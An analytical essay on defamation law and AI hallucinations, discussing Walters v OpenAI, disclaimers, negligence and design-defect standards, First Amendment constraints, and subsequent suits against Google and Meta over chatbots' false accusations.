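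OpenAI cited cases in which cautious wording defeated a claim. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) replied that those cases concerned opinions, predictions or advice. ChatGPT stated the embezzlement accusation as fact, with a general notice elsewhere on the screen. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins every story by admitting that it may not be true.

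The parties also disagreed about what Riehl believed. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he knew at once the summary was wrong and that Walters had no role in the foundation's finances. Walters quoted other passages from the same deposition, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". The two accounts are partly compatible, because Riehl could have known that ChatGPT had the wrong lawsuit and still wondered whether it had found a real one. OpenAI acknowledged this suspicion in a footnote, but argued that no reasonable user would have shared it. Riehl's disbelief was a weak basis for ending the case, because a court must read disputed evidence in favour of the party resisting summary judgment.

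The ruling is easier to defend if it depends on the specific signs that this answer was unreliable. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link, and he had the real complaint to compare with the summary. Most readers of a chatbot's answer have neither advantage. A head teacher might ask a chatbot about a job applicant, get an answer that includes an invented conviction, and believe it. The general disclaimer would still be on the screen, but the head teacher would have no document to check the answer against, and a chatbot that can search the web won't display a warning that it lacks internet access.

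If the disclaimer alone defeated the applicant's claim, almost nobody could sue. Calvert predicted before the ruling that accepting OpenAI's argument would make these suits "impossible to win" as long as developers supplied enough warnings. Goldman writes that if the disclaimers are sufficient, "this litigation genre is moot", although he thinks the case was too weak to teach much. Other judges could still decide differently about the head teacher, because the ruling was about someone "in Riehl's position" and a trial court's decision does not bind them.

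In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects that it will become harder to assume users won't take AI output as fact as people come to trust AI in their everyday and professional work. Some readers also never see a sign-up warning or accept terms of use. Musser and colleagues point out that search engines place AI-generated text above their ordinary results, where people who have never opened a chatbot will read it.

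### Do warnings prove that the developer was careful?

The ruling on fault depended much less on Riehl's knowledge. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. The judge rejected that theory, as Musser and colleagues had urged, because it would amount to strict liability.

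Walters needed to show what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that he offered no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output, and Walters did not rebut that testimony. The judge counted OpenAI's extensive warnings as further evidence that it had taken care.

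Warnings are reasonable evidence of care, but they show only that the developer took one precaution. The same developer may have skipped an affordable source check. Walters named no such check, so the judge never had to decide how much the warnings would count against a proven reasonable alternative design. Relying on industry practice is a further problem, according to Goldman, because OpenAI is large enough to set the standard by which courts will judge it.

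Both sides cited the warnings as evidence on actual malice. OpenAI argued that a company that tells users to expect errors is not reckless about the truth. Walters argued that the warnings proved OpenAI knew it was spreading falsehoods, and added that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth".

The judge held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, so he had to prove actual malice. She found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false, as quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). Goldman reads the opinion as implying that any steps against hallucination rule out actual malice. The quoted passage supports a narrower reading, in which the plaintiff must show that the developer knew of the particular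 falsehood. On that reading, a general disclaimer would do little to protect a developer that had received a complaint about a specific accusation and left it uncorrected.

Walters could not recover damages, because he conceded that the output had not harmed him. The law sometimes presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, but the judge held that his concession rebutted any presumption. He could not recover punitive damages either, because he had not shown actual malice and had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires. He argued that a correction would have been pointless once Riehl knew the truth. A products claim would also have failed because he conceded that he was not harmed.

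The job applicant would be in a stronger position than Walters, since the head teacher believed the accusation and rejected her because of it. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* accordingly describes the ruling as narrow, and lists harder cases such as falsehoods that reach millions of people and users who don't know that chatbots hallucinate. But the ruling on negligence would apply to her in full, so she would still need an expert to identify what the developer should have done. Brown's use of products liability to measure fault would help her more with this than any argument about the wording of a disclaimer.

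Lidsky and Daves would give warnings a larger role in *Inevitable Errors*. They propose that developers have a duty to warn users about hallucination and to keep search records for a limited time, so that plaintiffs can prove harm to their reputations. A developer that did both would count as a distributor, like a bookshop, which is generally liable only if it knows or has reason to know that the material is defamatory. Users who negligently spread a hallucination would be liable much as careless journalists are.

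That arrangement works reasonably well when a user publishes the accusation, because the victim then has someone else to sue. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* similarly suggests that an effective disclaimer may make the user more liable, since he repeats the claim after being told it may be wrong. But the head teacher believed the chatbot's answer and hired someone else without repeating the claim to anyone. The records might help the applicant discover why she lost the job, but if the developer had given its warning and did not know about the falsehood, she would probably have no defamation claim against anyone.

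## Would this liability reduce hallucination, and at what cost?

Brown wants liability to prevent false accusations as well as compensate the victims. In the introduction to her *Journal of Free Speech Law* article, as posted on The Volokh Conspiracy, she writes that a clear framework would "spur continued growth and innovation" and ensure proper attention to "preventing speech harms in the first instance." The claim about growth and innovation is plausible if clear rules let developers estimate their legal costs before they build anything. The effect on prevention depends on whether developers would save money by leaving out safeguards.

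### What a developer has to fear

If liability depends on state of mind, a developer faces little risk from a false accusation it never sees, and looking for one can increase that risk. Henderson and his co-authors warn in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that developers may choose not to inquire into what their models say or why. Correcting a model can also be risky, because writing training examples to stop a certain kind of falsehood shows that the developer knew the model could produce it.

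Under a design test, a developer no longer benefits from ignorance, because the plaintiff relies on what the developer could have built. The hypothetical source check costs $2.5 million a year and prevents $3.5 million of harm. A developer that omits it saves $2.5 million and probably pays no damages under a state-of-mind test, but under a design test it would owe $3.5 million to the people the check would have protected, so installing the check would be cheaper. A developer that installed it would owe nothing for the remaining harm and could afford to keep offering the chatbot.

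This calculation assumes that every victim sues and wins. If victims recovered only half of the avoidable losses, the developer would pay $1.75 million and would still save money by omitting the check. The check would save the developer money only if victims recovered more than about 71%. That share would be hard to reach because the accusations appear in private conversations, and people like the rejected job applicant may never learn of them. But legal fees and bad publicity would add to the developer's costs, and the search records that Lidsky and Daves want developers to keep would help more victims prove their losses.

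Clay Calvert, who has followed *Walters* for the American Enterprise Institute, has written twice about the incentives under existing law. In January 2025, while the case was pending, he wrote that letting a business escape liability for defamation gives it no incentive to improve its product. In June, after OpenAI had won, he argued in an article for AEI that the ruling encourages developers to warn users and to work as hard as they can to reduce falsehoods. He thought it would also teach journalists to verify what a chatbot tells them.

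The two positions are partly compatible. The judge counted OpenAI's work against hallucination as evidence of care, so a developer that had done none would have a weaker defense. But Walters proposed no alternative design, and OpenAI never had to explain why it hadn't done more. If a disclaimer alone can defeat a claim, developers also have less reason to improve accuracy, and Henderson and his co-authors expect some to spend their effort on boilerplate.

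Law firms' advice suggests which incentives are strongest now. Quinn Emanuel tells AI companies to set up a complaints procedure for false output, to warn users when a model lacks the information they want, and to keep educating courts about how language models work. The firm mentions efforts to reduce hallucination as a defence to negligence claims, but it doesn't recommend checking accusations before users see them. If courts adopted Brown's design test, lawyers would have good reason to recommend it.

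### Would developers withdraw useful functions?

Volokh worries that liability would deter good designs along with bad ones. He writes in The Volokh Conspiracy that jurors may sympathise with an injured person against a large corporation, and may find even the best possible design unreasonable because it produced some false accusations. He also doubts that jurors can tell strong expert evidence from weak when both sides hire experts. Developers would then limit what their chatbots say about real people, including much that is true.

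He also points out that a reporter can take extra care over one story, and usually knows whether its subject is a senator or a private citizen. A chatbot may not reliably tell the two apart. A developer worried about negligence claims from private citizens might therefore make its chatbot's answers about senators vaguer too, even though senators would have to prove actual malice.

This liability would be hardest on new companies. When Volokh wrote in 2023, OpenAI appeared to have more than $10 billion in funding, enough to hire the best lawyers and pay an occasional verdict. A small rival might not even be able to buy insurance.

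Volokh himself replies that these concerns apply to every industry that faces design-defect claims. The law doesn't exempt makers of driverless cars in order to promote innovation, and the threat of liability can push companies towards designs that are both new and safe. The rule that Musser and colleagues propose would also reduce the risk from juries. The plaintiff would have to identify a specific, feasible alternative design, and a judge could end the case before trial if the plaintiff had none. This would do a lot to address the fear of irrational verdicts, but it would do less about legal fees, since a small company would still have to pay experts to show that the plaintiff's alternative would not have worked.

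A developer under pressure can withdraw a model quickly, as Google did in 2025. Its Gemma model had fabricated defamatory stories about Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. When a Google executive told a Senate hearing that language models sometimes hallucinate, Blackburn replied, "you need to shut it down". Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day, according to RealClearBooks' *Chatbots Deserve Free Speech Rights, Too*.

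No court ordered Google to do this, so the episode is better evidence of a senator's influence than of what design liability would cause. Google could also give up consumer access to Gemma without losing much, because it still had Gemini to offer the public. Unlike Blackburn, a court applying the risk-utility test would have had to consider what Gemma's users lost. Still, a developer that reacts this way to a hearing might do the same after a large verdict.

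### Does the First Amendment require a guilty mind?

Kaminski's doubts in Jotwell about whether Brown's proposal can avoid the actual malice requirement come from *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a criminal case about a man who sent a singer hundreds of unwanted messages. The Supreme Court held that the state had to prove he was at least reckless about whether the messages would seem threatening, not just that a reasonable person would find them so. The Court reasoned that people who are unsure where the legal line falls will avoid lawful speech near it, and that requiring a culpable state of mind leaves them some room for error. Brown's design test has no such requirement. Kaminski still hopes a products-liability approach will survive the Court's recent decisions, and she sees some room for it in the reasoning of *Counterman*.

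A public figure bringing a standalone products claim would face an even closer precedent. The Reverend Jerry Falwell sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody advertisement. As Calvert recounts, the jury rejected his libel claim but found for him on intentional infliction of emotional distress. In 1988 the Supreme Court overturned that verdict, holding that a public figure could not recover for such a publication without proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court could easily treat a products claim over a chatbot's words as another attempt to avoid this requirement.

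A defender of Brown's approach could answer that a developer, unlike *Hustler*'s editors, chooses only a design, not the words. Henderson and his co-authors think the constitutional limits on defamation apply less to AI, which has no state of mind. But the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. Musser and colleagues use this right to defend the fault requirement, and it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot or its developer counts as a speaker. *The Listener's First Amendment* also argues that the inquiry belongs "with the audience rather than the technology."

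Brown's second approach, which uses the design test to measure fault within a defamation claim, mostly avoids the problem when the plaintiff is a private figure. *Gertz* lets states impose liability for negligence in those cases, and *Counterman* left that rule in place. Volokh raises the possibility that *Gertz* should not extend to every claim about an AI company's design, because the Court was thinking about lawsuits over individual stories. He considers this argument more plausible when a claim goes beyond simple failures such as not checking quotations.

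However, limits on damages would reduce what the developer risks from each claim. Quinn Emanuel notes that when the statement involves a matter of public concern, even a private plaintiff may need to prove actual malice to recover presumed damages. Otherwise, she can recover only for harm she can prove.

Public figures would still have to prove actual malice, and a poor design rarely proves it. The requirement looks secure for now. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's suit against CNN, which Techdirt describes as an attempt to overturn the standard, though Justice Clarence Thomas criticised the standard again. Under Brown's second approach, the pressure to improve designs would therefore come mainly from suits by private people, about whom a model's statements are most likely to be guesses.

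### Would the rule reward the wrong designs?

Henderson and his co-authors worry instead that developers may respond to liability with designs that reduce lawsuits without making chatbots more truthful. A developer that can't predict what its chatbot will say about people could avoid defamation by making it say only positive things about them, or nothing at all. Such a chatbot might conceal true information about a sexual predator. Section 230 could also distort designs. A developer whose system only copies other people's words may be immune, but may lose that immunity if the system rewrites them to remove something harmful.

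The risk-utility test partly addresses this problem, because a court must count lost true answers against the proposed design. A plaintiff should therefore lose if her only alternative is a chatbot that never mentions anyone's crimes. But a developer could still choose that design voluntarily. People the chatbot falsely accuses can sue, whereas a parent who hires a dangerous babysitter because the chatbot didn't mention the babysitter's crimes would have great difficulty suing. Developers would therefore have a legal reason to prefer silence even if courts applied the test perfectly. The main pressure against silence is commercial, since users may abandon a chatbot that won't answer ordinary questions about politicians.

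A developer may also fear that improving its model will prove the old one was defective. In federal court, though, plaintiffs generally cannot use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. They can use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes that. The rule also doesn't exclude evidence of what the developer knew about the problem before the injury.

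Henderson and his co-authors would remove the state-of-mind requirement from defamation law for AI-generated speech. They reject strict liability, however, because it could shut down a promising industry. A false statement would lead to liability only if the system's design departed from the usual methods of reducing falsehoods. Companies that followed recognised best practices would have a safe harbour from liability. These practices might include human feedback during training and, for persistent errors, a complaints procedure with safeguards against people trying to remove true statements.

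This proposal resembles Brown's, since both would base liability on the system's design instead of anyone's beliefs. It would also face the same constitutional difficulty with public figures. But with a safe harbour, a developer knows in advance when it has done enough, which it cannot know under the risk-utility test. Small companies would benefit most from that certainty, so a safe harbour would serve Brown's aim of a clear framework better than her own test. However, a list of practices goes out of date. A developer could follow a list from 2023, ignore a cheap and effective safeguard invented in 2025, and keep its protection. Under Brown's test, it would have to consider the new safeguard.

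### What the lawsuits have done so far

In November 2025, The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reported at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years, none of which appeared to have reached a jury. The previous month, PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* cited The Wall Street Journal's finding that no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

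Brown told The New York Times that she expected few if any of these cases to go to trial. A verdict against one developer could prompt many claims from other people who discover falsehoods about themselves, so she predicted that companies would settle whenever they were vulnerable.

In April 2025 Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta because its Llama model had placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. He was at home in Tennessee that day, and he alleged that he had repeatedly told Meta about the error. Meta settled in August without formally responding to the complaint and made him an adviser on its AI. It later said it had made "tremendous strides" in improving accuracy and reducing political bias, but would not disclose whether it had paid him for the advisory work.

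The prospect of such settlements can make developers more careful, because settling costs money and may require changes to the product. But if the agreement is confidential, other developers can't learn from it which design to change, and the next plaintiff has no ruling to cite. A company can also satisfy one prominent critic without helping others much. Starbuck's work on political bias, for instance, may not help a teacher if the same model confuses her with a convict. And if developers settle strong claims and fight weak ones, the published rulings will come mostly from cases like *Walters*, and the law will look more favourable to developers than their private payments suggest.

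Google is fighting a second suit by Starbuck, in Delaware. Starbuck lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal conviction. Google moved to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. On 24 July, in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) denied the motion in full, relying on established defamation law and Delaware's "minimal" requirements for a complaint. She took no position on whether claims over AI output are viable, because Google assumed for this motion that such output can be defamatory. She did not have to consider products liability, because defamation is the only claim in the complaint.

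Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023, and Google's lawyers received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements came on 14 August. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts normally assess fault at the moment of publication. Ignoring a complaint therefore doesn't make an earlier answer malicious, but each new answer is a new publication. Volokh wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that continuing to publish false statements after Google's executives and lawyers knew of them might be enough to show actual malice. But Adams had not seen the letters and did not know which accusations they identified. If they didn't mention the invented rape accusation, they are much weaker evidence that Google knew of it.

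Starbuck also alleges, based on the chatbot's own statements, that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge would not rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that the tool could examine its own programming. Volokh considers the chatbot's supposed admissions a red herring. A system that invents criminal records is an unreliable source on its own design, and Starbuck would do better to obtain Google's records of how it tested the model.

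Another suit concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it places above its search results. James Keene is an author who once helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer. He alleges that Overviews described Keene himself as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let Keene's claims over three of four statements proceed on 14 September 2026. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Durkin distinguished *Walters*, reasoning that someone who searches for Keene's net worth wants facts and has no obvious reason to doubt the answer. Keene must prove actual malice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). His amended complaint of 14 October alleges that Google privately apologised but that false statements continued into late September 2026.

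Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is better placed to use Brown's second approach. It is probably a private figure, so it would need to prove only negligence. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews showed customers a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company documented $388,000 in cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000, and is seeking at least $110 million. Brown and Volokh told The New York Times that the case looked particularly strong. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026).

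Keene and Wolf River both allege that the pages cited in the Overviews did not contain the accusations. A fairly modest alternative design would compare each accusation with the cited page and withhold any accusation the page doesn't support. Google's system already supplies the links, so the drawbacks would mainly be extra computing and the loss of some true answers. Wolf River could offer this design as evidence of negligence without having to persuade the court that a search summary is a product.

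It is hard to tell whether the lawsuits have made AI more accurate. Google said it acted quickly to fix the statements about Wolf River, but a search in November 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, still produced the false claim about the attorney general. Google's Gemini 4 Argon later had a 4% hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience test, but competition for customers could explain that as easily as fear of liability.

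The suits by Starbuck and Keene also depend heavily on what Google did after someone complained. A 2026 Munich ruling that held Google liable for AI Overviews linking two publishers to fraudulent schemes did too. Google had left the statements uncorrected after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, ASIS International (2026) reports. Google said in June that it would appeal (Foo 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*). Such liability gives a developer a reason to answer complaints promptly, but much less reason to prevent the first false accusation. Wolf River's negligence claim could create a stronger incentive for prevention if Wolf River can show that Google should have installed a safeguard before anyone complained.
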